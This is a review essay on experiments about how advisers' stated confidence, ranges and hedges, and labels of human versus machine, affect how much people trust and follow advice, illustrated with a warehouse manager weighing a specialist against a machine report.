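*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1976 trial in which analysts at the American Defense Intelligence Agency added a percentage probability to their judgments, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The director, Samuel Wilson, had wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages for at least another year.

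Marchio thinks the experiment ended largely because the officials who had pushed for it left. It had also won over few people outside the Defense Department. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little concern about the usual "probably" and "likely", even though people admitted that the words meant different things to different readers. The earlier enthusiasm may have come mainly from people who already liked numbers, since only about one survey in six was returned.

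Several analysts in the trial worried that percentages would suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch could justify. This objection is stronger against "37%" than against "between 20% and 45%", which is no more precise than Directive 203's "unlikely" and states the range openly. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that an analyst must have a rough probability in mind to choose the right word from an official scale, so the analyst might as well report it. Even so, only 16 of the 379 declassified American estimates they examined expressed any probability in numbers, and that count includes estimates with phrases like "close to even".

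In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers mislead decision-makers by asking national security professionals to judge proposals for risky action. Those who read numerical assessments were less willing to support the action than those who read verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information first. This contradicts analysts' fear that percentages would make officials bolder. It is also encouraging for a calibrated dissenter, since readers became more careful when given a number.

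Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker judges. The analysts' worry about false precision may thus apply better to writers than to readers. The researchers think training might correct the overconfidence, but training requires feedback, and the 1976 trial provided little. Don Mathis, one of the analysts who took part, told Marchio that the percentages had not always worked well. He blamed too little training in some cases, and the agency's failure to track whose judgments had turned out right.

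## Experiments in which human advisers express doubt

A manager who understands a hedge correctly may still give the expert's advice less weight because the expert hedged. To measure this effect, psychologists keep the advice the same and change only how sure the adviser sounds. Some of these experiments suggest that expressing doubt ruins an adviser's influence, while others suggest that it does no harm. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers had their advisers say.

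### How to vary an adviser's confidence

In the first experiment of Sah and colleagues, 184 people, most of them students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, a participant assigned probabilities totaling 100% across fourteen ten-pound bands. An adviser then named one band and gave a confidence level, such as 65%. The participant could revise the guess before learning the true weight. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. At the end, participants rated the adviser's credibility.

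The advisers were fictional, so the researchers could set their confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers gave an average confidence of 95%, and hesitant ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the correct weight band for each of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones were always off by two to four bands. Each participant got an adviser with one of the four combinations of confidence and accuracy. The researchers then showed five more photographs, without confidence figures or true weights, to test whether the adviser's influence lasted.

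People moved 0.71 of the way to the advice on average, far more than the usual 0.2 to 0.3, probably because the researchers had told them that the adviser had seen full-length photographs. What people know about an adviser strongly affects how much they use the advice in these experiments. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018), 104 students estimated the number of coins in a glass. The weight of advice was 0.51 when it came from a trained adviser and 0.20 when it came from an untrained one, though the trained adviser's figures were also better. An expert who hedges therefore usually starts with more influence than the anonymous advisers in most experiments.

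In 2001, Sniezek and Van Swol let real advisers express whatever confidence they felt and found that confident advisers were more persuasive. But as Sah and colleagues point out, the confident advisers also tended to be right. The advisers earned a reward when the people they advised were correct, and both sides knew it. Following the more confident adviser was therefore sensible, so the result can't show whether confidence persuades people when it is unrelated to accuracy.

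### Two advisers who are right equally often

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), by Paul Price and Eric Stone, compared advisers who differed in confidence but not in accuracy. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Both advisers favored the same outcome for every stock and were correct on 18 of them. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other added about 15 percentage points to each judgment, turning a 65% chance into 80%.

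Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the last of the three experiments, students also wrongly remembered this adviser as having been right about more stocks. The confidence heuristic misled them even though they had seen how every stock turned out.

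The students' preference is easier to understand if they judged the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose the calibrated adviser always says 75% and the overconfident one 90%. The overconfident adviser is then closer to the truth on 18 stocks and further from it on six, so anyone who counts wins will prefer that adviser. The calibrated adviser still has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.21, because the score heavily penalises the six confident misses. Sah and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, and add that the students made no forecasts of their own and seem to have had no money at stake.

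### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. It separates advisers' statements about their own uncertainty, such as "I am not sure who will win", from statements about the chance of an outcome, such as "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win", which an adviser can make with complete assurance.

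In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser, but the underlying forecasts were always good because the researchers took them from betting markets. The researchers varied whether the adviser sounded sure and whether the advice allowed for more than one outcome. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how competent, knowledgeable and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), describe the wordings and how participants responded to them.

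| What the adviser said | Rating against the same advice without the hedge or boast |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" | Lower |
| The team "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that …" | About the same |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | No lower |
| The team is "more likely" to win | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Higher |
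| "I am very confident that …" | Higher |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than flat predictions when they made their own forecasts. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When one gave flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, 82.4% preferred the adviser who gave approximate chances when that adviser came second, and 83.8% did when that adviser came first.

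This is a large effect, and it contradicts the belief that an adviser must fake certainty. But baseball is an unusually favorable setting for advisers who hedge. Fans know that nobody can be certain of a single game, so a flat "the Cubs will win" sounds naive. The blog post's writer, who produces population projections for local councils, suspects that predictions made with 100% confidence lacked credibility. In a seventh study, in a laboratory, people preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was high than when it was close to 50%.

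The result for "probably" is a problem for intelligence analysts, because readers largely agreed on the word's meaning in Wark's survey and the British yardstick includes "probable". People can't have marked it down only because it is vague, since "more likely" is just as vague and did no harm. Perhaps "probably" sounds like softening a prediction and "more likely" like comparing two teams, but that is a guess.

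Related research compares advisers who describe a situation as uncertain with those who say they are uncertain themselves. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accept a decision-maker's uncertainty about an outcome more readily when it is phrased as "It is uncertain" than as "I am uncertain". Similarly, *When leaders disclose uncertainty* reports that leaders who said "it is uncertain" about a choice were rated as more competent than those who said "I am uncertain", but less competent than those who expressed certainty.

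Grammar alone doesn't explain which hedges count against an adviser. Saying "I am X% confident", which is about the speaker, didn't hurt advisers, but saying "will probably win", which is about the game, did. A better explanation may be that people mark advisers down for seeming not to have worked out an answer. Someone who gives a figure has evidently thought about the odds, even if the figure is only 57%.

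Advisers can also make a claim less convincing by saying they are certain of it. In nine studies with 2,784 people, Teigen and Juanchich (2024), *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found that readers often trusted claims marked as "certain" less than plain statements. In one study, two men in a pub each estimated a driving distance, and one added "I am certain". Of the participants, 58% thought the man who just stated the distance was more confident. Mentioning certainty suggests that someone might disagree, or that the speaker is judging rather than reporting a fact. These results seem to conflict with the higher ratings for "I am very confident" in the table, though rating a sports tip is different from deciding which of two speakers sounds surer. In the warehouse case, the machine's report is a plain statement that the crossing will close, which is often the most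 convincing form.

### Adding a range to a forecast

The 2018 studies relied heavily on ratings. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons directly measured how much people followed advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Ten were about sports, one was about deaths from COVID-19 and one was about other people's answers to a survey.

Participants first made their own forecast. They then saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Half saw only this figure, while the rest also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own figure or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if their choice was close to the result.

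Adding the range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The typical gain was about three percentage points. In the largest study, with 3,842 people, the share of choices that followed the advice rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. In the COVID-19 study, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52.

Ten of the 12 studies attributed the advice to a statistical model, so they are only indirect evidence about human experts. The two studies with a human adviser showed gains of about four and six points, somewhat larger than average. In one of these, the adviser's figures were random and participants' own forecasts were better, but people still followed the adviser more often when the guess came with a range (35.4% against 31.1%). Ranges can therefore increase over-reliance as well as justified reliance.

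One of Gaertig and Simmons's two explanations is that a range makes the adviser seem more credible. In the survey study, people rated the same best guesses as more accurate when a range came with them. They followed the advice equally often whether the adviser gave a 75% range or a wider 95% one. They seem to have given the adviser credit for acknowledging uncertainty, without paying much attention to how much there was.

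The other explanation is that a range shows people when their own guess is implausible. Among survey-study participants whose guess was outside the 75% range, seeing the range raised the share following the advice from 37.1% to 44.8%. Among those whose guess was inside, the share fell from 25.4% to 23.4%, which could be chance. The split was clearer in the COVID-19 study, where seeing the range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 for people whose guess was outside it and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 for those inside. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the sports studies also showed gains for people inside the range.

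If this holds for probabilities as well as quantities, the width of an expert's range could matter a lot to someone who dissents. Suppose the warehouse manager puts the chance of closure at 70% after discounting the machine's report. A specialist who writes "between 20% and 45%" tells the manager that 70% is too high. If the specialist writes "between 20% and 75%", the manager can take that as permission to carry on. The specialist should still give the wider range if it is the honest one.

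All these effects are small compared with people's preference for their own forecasts. The statistical models outperformed participants in every study designed to give good advice, yet people mostly submitted their own figures. In one study, participants had to choose between using all of their own predictions and all of the model's. Only 10.4% chose the model's predictions when they came without ranges, and 17.5% when they came with ranges.

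### When the adviser turns out to be wrong

Confidence counts against a person when others can see that it was misplaced. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with mock trials in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted doubt, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students believed the confident witness more than the doubtful one when there was no mistake, but less when there was. A doubtful prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who didn't.

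The second experiment is closer to the warehouse manager's problem than the sports studies are, because its two sources contradicted each other. In it, 103 people received conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first they found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they found the uncertain witness more credible, although both witnesses had made the same kind of error and it was unrelated to the accident.

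MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue, based on two further experiments with conflicting witnesses, that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a source's calibration. They then judge whether the source's confidence was justified. This helps a calibrated expert who faces an overconfident rival, but only if the rival's errors are revealed before the decision.

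Sah and colleagues also examined what happens when people don't see the true answers. In their first experiment, everyone saw the true weights, and the results broadly supported Tenney's findings. Inaccurate advisers were rated less credible on average if they had been confident (2.23) than if they had been hesitant (2.84). Accurate advisers were rated a little more credible if they had been confident (4.00 against 3.67). How far people moved their guesses depended on the adviser's accuracy, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

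In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants saw the adviser's results for free, some could buy them for one lottery ticket per photograph, and some never saw them. A perfect answer earned only two tickets, so buying the results used up half of that reward.

| Access to the adviser's results | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
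| One ticket each | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gap in the free condition could be chance, but the other two are too large for that. When people had no way to check, the hesitant adviser had about a third less influence than the confident one. People with no access to the results rated the confident adviser only slightly more credible (3.54 against 3.20), so trust ratings can miss a big difference in reliance.

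When checking cost a ticket, people also checked the wrong adviser more often, buying results an average of 1.58 times over five photographs for a hesitant adviser and 0.63 times for a confident one. People who never bought results gave the confident adviser a weight of 0.83 and the hesitant one 0.42, while buyers gave both about 0.67. Buyers and non-buyers may have differed to begin with, so this doesn't prove that checking removes the extra weight given to a confident adviser, but it fits the results from the condition in which checking was free.

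Hedging with a percentage badly hurt Sah's hesitant advisers but not the advisers in Gaertig and Simmons, because the two teams compared different things. In the baseball studies, the alternative to a 57% chance was a flat prediction with no number, and readers could tell that the flat prediction overstated its certainty. In the weight-guessing task, people heard 30% or 95%, and an adviser who is 95% sure of a weight range should get more weight than one who is 30% sure, unless the listener has better information. Expressing doubt as a number seems to be safe, though a number that expresses a lot of doubt still lowers the adviser's influence.

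The listeners went wrong only because the experimenters had made some advisers badly calibrated. A hesitant adviser who gave 30% confidence but named the right band five times out of five was far too modest, and without feedback the listeners could not tell. Experts who routinely understate their confidence to be safe put themselves in the same position as that adviser.

### Do experts gain by admitting doubt?

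In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) report three experiments on consumer choices in which experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. Their explanation is that people don't expect an expert to be unsure or a novice to be certain, so the incongruity gets their attention and makes them think harder about the message.

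Løhre and colleagues repeated the second of the three experiments in 2024 with 1,018 people and found no sign of the reversal. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 of a standard deviation, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.52. Its effect for non-experts was smaller and could have been zero. The advantage for experts is modest. If you picked one reader of the certain expert and one of the unsure expert at random, the first would be more persuaded about 58% of the time. But the effect is in the opposite direction from the original claim, so experts should not expect sounding unsure to make them more persuasive.

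There is better support for expressing less than full confidence. In the mock-trial study *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses were most credible when they were moderately confident. Palmeira and Heath found that reflective thinkers see more expertise in moderate confidence, but that reflective thinking stops mattering when the situation itself is highly certain. They also found that advisers signal expertise by varying their confidence from one forecast to the next. An analyst who writes "95%" about one border and "60%" about another may seem to know both better than one who writes "likely" about each.

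### Which hedges an expert can afford

The warehouse specialist would do badly to write "I am not sure, but I think the crossing will stay open", but would probably lose little by writing "There is about a 35% chance that the crossing will close". Both sentences are honest, but only the second makes clear that the specialist has an estimate. "The crossing will probably stay open" is riskier than it looks. None of these wordings can give a 35% estimate as much influence as a 95% one, and a specialist who wants that much influence would have to give up calibration.

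Admitting personal doubt does help in one case, when the decision can wait. Løhre and Teigen found that people accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. The specialist can safely say "I don't know yet, and the ministry does" if the trucks can wait an hour. But if they must leave now, the manager can't act on that admission and can act on the answer in the machine's report.

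It is hard to judge how far these results apply to a written assessment with lives or large sums at stake. The sports forecasters risked a bonus of a few cents per game, and nearly everyone else in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer. Gaertig and Simmons note that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to the forecast. But the national security professionals whom Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested became more cautious when they read numbers, which suggests that serious readers use them.

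A reader might also accept odds on a ball game but not on a matter of fact, such as whether the ministry has already signed a closure order. There, "60%" may sound as if the expert hasn't found out. The survey study offers some evidence against this. Its participants were estimating how 100 people had already answered, so somebody knew the true figure. Adding a range still raised the share who followed the adviser by six percentage points.

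Written assessments also give reasons, which most of these experiments left out. Pulford and colleagues expect the confidence heuristic to matter most where arguments are hard to put into words, and they cite evidence that a person who knows the right answer can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. A specialist writing a memo can explain what the border records show, so expressing doubt probably reduces the specialist's influence less in a good memo than in a bare "30% confident". Leaving out the speaker's voice and manner may matter less than leaving out reasons. Sah and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek in which written statements of confidence affected people more than any other factor, even when adviser and advisee met face to face.

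The experiments differ most from real life in how quickly and clearly they give feedback. Tenney's jurors learned of the witness's mistake within minutes, whereas a confident forecast about a foreign government may take years to be proved wrong, or may be too vague ever to be. Until then, the manager is in the same position as the participants who never saw the adviser's results and who gave the confident adviser a weight of 0.93.

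The manager may also pass the advice on to others. The population forecaster who wrote about Gaertig and Simmons's studies finds that planners usually want one number for each year, even though they know the future is uncertain. This is partly because they have to explain the figures to elected politicians, and a single number is easier to explain. So even when a planner understands and accepts a range, the politicians may vote without seeing it.

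## Experiments that change only the label, human or machine

The warehouse specialist is competing with a machine, which the manager may treat differently from an equally confident colleague even before reading its report. To test for this, researchers give all participants the same advice and change only whether it is attributed to a person or a machine. Because the wording and quality stay constant, any difference in how people respond must come from what they already believe about machines and people.

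Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who introduced the first term in 2015, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not watched the algorithm fail usually gave an estimate more weight if they thought an algorithm had produced it, though less reliably when the alternative was their own estimate. The two results are compatible, and Logg and colleagues note that other researchers have cited an influential paper on the effect of seeing an algorithm err as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

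### How sure a silent machine seems

People may also think a machine is more confident than a person, which is different from preferring its advice. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested this in seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each.

In the first experiment, participants looked at pairs of speckled images and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched two other agents do the same task, one introduced as another person and the other as a robot. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' answers and response times from the same earlier participant's record, so the robot and the person were equally accurate and fast.

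The agents never expressed confidence, so participants had to infer it from behaviour, and they did this sensibly. They thought an agent was surer when it answered quickly, and when it was right (an average rating of 55) rather than wrong (45). Easier trials raised their ratings when the agent was right and lowered them when it was wrong. People's confidence in their own answers follows the same pattern, presumably because they often notice when they have made a mistake on an easy trial.

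Even so, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. Trial difficulty affected their ratings of the robot only about half as much as their ratings of the person, as if they expected a machine to be sure even of hard cases. Speed affected their ratings of the robot slightly more than their ratings of the person. A chatbot that answers a hard question within seconds may therefore seem sure partly because it was quick.

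| Task | Machine described as | Rated confidence, machine | Rated confidence, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| The same, with fast, machine-like responses from both agents | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, without pictures of the agents | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
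| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The task about countries is the most similar to asking a chatbot a factual question, and it showed a gap of only four points. In the first experiment, the gap was widest at the start, particularly for people who had just watched the other person. It narrowed but did not disappear as they saw more of the robot's choices, some of them wrong. Participants also judged the machine more competent and more trustworthy than the person in every experiment except the one on emotions.

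In the fifth experiment, which is not in the table, 52 people looked for the faint pattern, saw what another participant or a computer algorithm had chosen, and could then change their answer. They did so in 29.5% of disagreements, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they changed more often for the algorithm. The size of this effect is hard to judge, and the result is weaker evidence than the confidence ratings. The statistical model implies that the odds of changing were about four times as high for the algorithm. But the averages given for the two advisers, read in the usual way for such a model, would mean that people changed their answer in 87% and 61% of disagreements, which can't be right if the overall figure was 29.5%.

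### Where the extra confidence comes from

The machine had no advantage when the task was to name the emotion on a face, possibly because people don't expect machines to be good at reading emotions and so have no reason to think they would be sure. People also gave a higher rating to whichever agent they watched second. The human got 73 and the algorithm 69 when the algorithm came first, and the algorithm got 71 and the human 67 when the human came first. Some participants said afterwards that the other person's choices had surprised them, so seeing a human make odd choices may have improved their opinion of the machine.

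The seventh experiment directly tested whether beliefs about accuracy change how confident an agent seems. Participants first watched two algorithms try to find the pattern. One was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, stopped showing which answers were correct, and asked participants to rate how confident each algorithm seemed. The previously better algorithm was rated 58.9 and the other 55.1. Since the two now behaved identically, the difference must have come from what participants had seen earlier.

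This shows that beliefs about accuracy are a cause, but probably not the only one. A 25-point difference in accuracy raised the ratings by less than four points, while calling an agent a robot raised them by more than eight in the first experiment. If the effect grew in proportion, beliefs about accuracy could fully explain the effect of the robot label only if people thought robots were more than 50 points more accurate than humans, which is impossible in a task where guessing gives 50%. However, a belief formed over years may be stronger than one formed over 44 trials. Colombatto and Fleming think that a general tendency to see machines as confident adds to the effect of beliefs about accuracy.

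The machine's report could therefore seem more certain to the warehouse manager than the specialist's, even if neither contained a hedge. Rewriting the machine's report in a cautious tone might not remove the whole difference. However, the experiments did not use written advice, and a reader who sees an unhedged "will close" may not look for further signs of confidence.

### People who only judge advice and people who must use it

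Someone can think a machine is confident and still prefer to take advice from a person. Manhui Jin, Zhiyong Yang, Traci Freling and Narayanan Janakiraman argue in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a paper in the American Marketing Association's *Generative AI* special issue, that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put people in different roles. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, separates bystanders, who only evaluate what a human or an AI has produced, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference.

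The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives health plans as an example. People rate an AI-generated plan as highly as a human one if they don't have to follow it, but they are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends. The preference for human advice was weaker when a decision was "psychologically distant", for example because it had little personal relevance. The warehouse manager's own health and savings are not at stake, and the people who need the stock may live hundreds of miles away. On this account, the manager should have a weaker preference for the specialist's advice than a patient would have for a doctor's.

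A larger meta-analysis suggests that the average resistance to machines is small. *Not all AI is created equal* pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades and found that people responded about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably to AI than to humans. If you picked at random one person who had judged a human and one who had judged an AI, the first would have the more favourable view about 56% of the time. Responses were worst for robots and better for AI assistants and plain algorithms. They were also worse in transport and public safety than in business, where AI improves productivity. Only 67 of the 440 effects concerned what people did, rather than what they thought or said they would do, so the average is a better guide to people's attitudes to AI than to whether they rely on it.

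Some experiments in which people make the decision themselves find no preference for either source. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. A card beside each face gave a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. The cards were the same for everyone, except that they attributed the predictions to humans for one group and to AI for the other. On average, people's answers matched the predictions labelled human on 46.9 faces and those labelled AI on 48.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

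These figures overstate how much people followed the predictions. Because exactly half of the predictions were wrong, someone who ignored the cards would still match them on about 40 faces, however accurate they were. The cards therefore changed only seven or eight answers out of 80, so the experiment could hardly have found a large difference between the two labels.

Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who got AI predictions, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people who got human predictions, those who trusted other people more did no worse. This is a correlation, and the two attitude scales aren't equivalent, but it suggests that a label with no effect on average can still lead people who feel positive about AI to rely on it too much.

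### Cadets, algorithms and human analysts

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, varied both the source of the advice and how well tested that source was. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, with clouding hiding some of the features. After giving a first answer, they usually got a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

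The researchers varied their second variable, which they call "confidence", by changing how they described the adviser's preparation. In the high-confidence version, cadets read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task. In the low-confidence version, they read that the adviser was still being tested and trained. The recommendation itself was equally flat in tone in both versions, so the experiment shows how people respond to a description of an adviser's preparation, not to a confident or hesitant manner.

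Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. These people had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. The survey covered nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, but in China and Russia it included only city dwellers.

| Advice | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
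|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but whether it was an algorithm or a person made little difference. Among the 702 members of the public, neither the source nor the testing had a statistically significant effect. Both had significant effects in the full survey of 9,000, where people were especially likely to switch after high-confidence advice. However, a sample that large can detect effects too small to matter much in practice.

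The reported switching rates are probably too low. The paper's summary tables show that cadets switched on 14% of the tasks that came with advice, and the public on 23%, about double the overall rates of 6.5% and 11.6% given in the text. Leaving out the tasks without advice can't explain such a large gap. More likely, the researchers counted the switches after one kind of advice, such as AI advice, but divided them by all the tasks with any advice. In that case, the rates for AI and human advice should add up to the rates in the tables. The public's do add up to 23%, and the cadets' add up to 12.6%, which is close to 14%. If this explanation is right, cadets switched about 17% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 9% for an untested one. The comparisons between kinds of advice would still hold, because each kind came up about equally often.

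Cadets were also less likely to switch to a wrong answer from the AI. On the easier tasks, where a careful person could check the answer, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public did so, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to take advice. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because the adjustment included practice scores and the difference remained. The three years between the two surveys could also have contributed.

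The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, with "algorithm aversion" at 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are almost certainly too high. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 tasks, which is about the total number of easier tasks with AI advice that 236 cadets would have done. It therefore seems to include tasks on which a cadet had already given the same correct answer as the AI and had nothing to change. If so, the measure counts cadets who agreed with the AI as averse to it, and is useless for comparing aversion with over-reliance.

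In the original survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and those with the most were better calibrated. The cadets had more experience and knowledge of AI than the public on every measure. They were also more excited about AI but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans.

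### Why the label helps the machine in some studies and the human in others

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference can explain their results with certainty.

| Task | What participants did | The human in the comparison | Advantage from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns, comparing populations | Rated the agent's confidence, or took advice | Another participant | Machine |
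| Naming emotions | Rated the agent's confidence | Another participant | Neither |
| Spotting synthetic faces | Decided with advice | Unspecified humans | Neither |
| Identifying aircraft | Decided with advice | A human analyst | Neither, or slightly the machine |
| Giving health advice | Rated the advice | A licensed nurse | Human |

Whether people prefer AI or a human depends a good deal on the type of task. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effects, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for advice tailored to an individual. Finding a faint pattern meets both conditions, while reading an emotion fails the first and health advice may fail the second. A forecast about a border crossing doesn't need to be personal, but it isn't clear that people think machines are better at it. The manager might think it depends on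 processing a lot of news, which favours the machine, or on understanding what ministers are likely to do, which favours the specialist.

Preferences for the human or the machine do not divide neatly between bystanders and decision-makers. In the pattern experiments, people favoured the machine when they were only watching and, it seems, when they had to choose. In the health study, people who only read advice to somebody else preferred the human. One reason may be that bystanders in the meta-analysis often judged content that humans and machines had actually produced, so the texts could have differed as well as the labels.

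The year of a study matters too, because people's experience of AI has changed quickly. Colombatto and Fleming registered the plan for their first experiment in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 they registered the last experiment that favoured the machine over a human, and a year later they registered the emotion experiment, in which the machine lost its advantage. That may be because of the task, as they argue, or partly because people had by then spent a year watching chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's views did not change much between 2022 and 2025, but that is an assumption, and *Not all AI is created equal* describes responses to AI as rapidly evolving.

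The description of the human adviser may be the most important difference for the warehouse specialist. When a machine beats "another participant", its competitor is an anonymous stranger with no special skill. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, used a much stronger human competitor. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults the same health advice and attributed it to a licensed nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21, according to Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. The human nurse's credentials probably raised her advice's rating, but presenting the machine as a specialist did not raise its rating above ChatGPT's.

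Earlier research found that descriptions of human advisers also affect how much people follow their advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Nothing else about the samples or tasks independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. A good description therefore gave an adviser 50% more influence than a poor one, a much bigger effect than the label "AI" had on the cadets.

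Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice fitted common sense. Advice that fitted scored 3.46 on average, while accurate advice that did not fit scored 3.12. This gap was about as large as the one between the nurse and the machines, and it was wider when the patient had chest pain than when the question was about eggs and cholesterol. A specialist who contradicts what the manager expects may thus lose much of the benefit of being a known expert, especially when the stakes are high.

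Even so, the specialist would do well to sign the assessment and mention the ten years of border records. If the manager sees it only as a line from "an analyst", next to a report from a machine the manager considers well tested, the specialist loses the one advantage that these experiments suggest a human expert still has.

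## Experiments that set model-written advice against human-written advice

To test whether people would follow a machine's own words over an expert's, researchers have people and language models each write advice, then compare how much influence it has. Label experiments can't test this because they give everyone the same text. Comparing separately written advice is closer to the warehouse manager's situation, but the results are harder to explain because the texts differ in many ways at once. Also, the human advisers in most of these studies were ordinary participants with no special knowledge.

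| Advice about | Model and year of release | Human advisers | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK law | GPT-4o, 2024 | Three lawyers | Stated willingness to act |
| Health | GPT-3, 2020 | Doctors on a website | Ratings, and stated tendency to follow |
| Reasoning questions | GPT-5, 2025 | Other participants | Answers after a conversation |
| A charitable donation | ChatGPT-5.5, 2026 | Other participants | Ratings, and real donations |
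| Choosing a fund | GPT-5 mini, 2025 | Other participants, and some financial advisers | Choices that affected pay |

### Lawyers against GPT-4o

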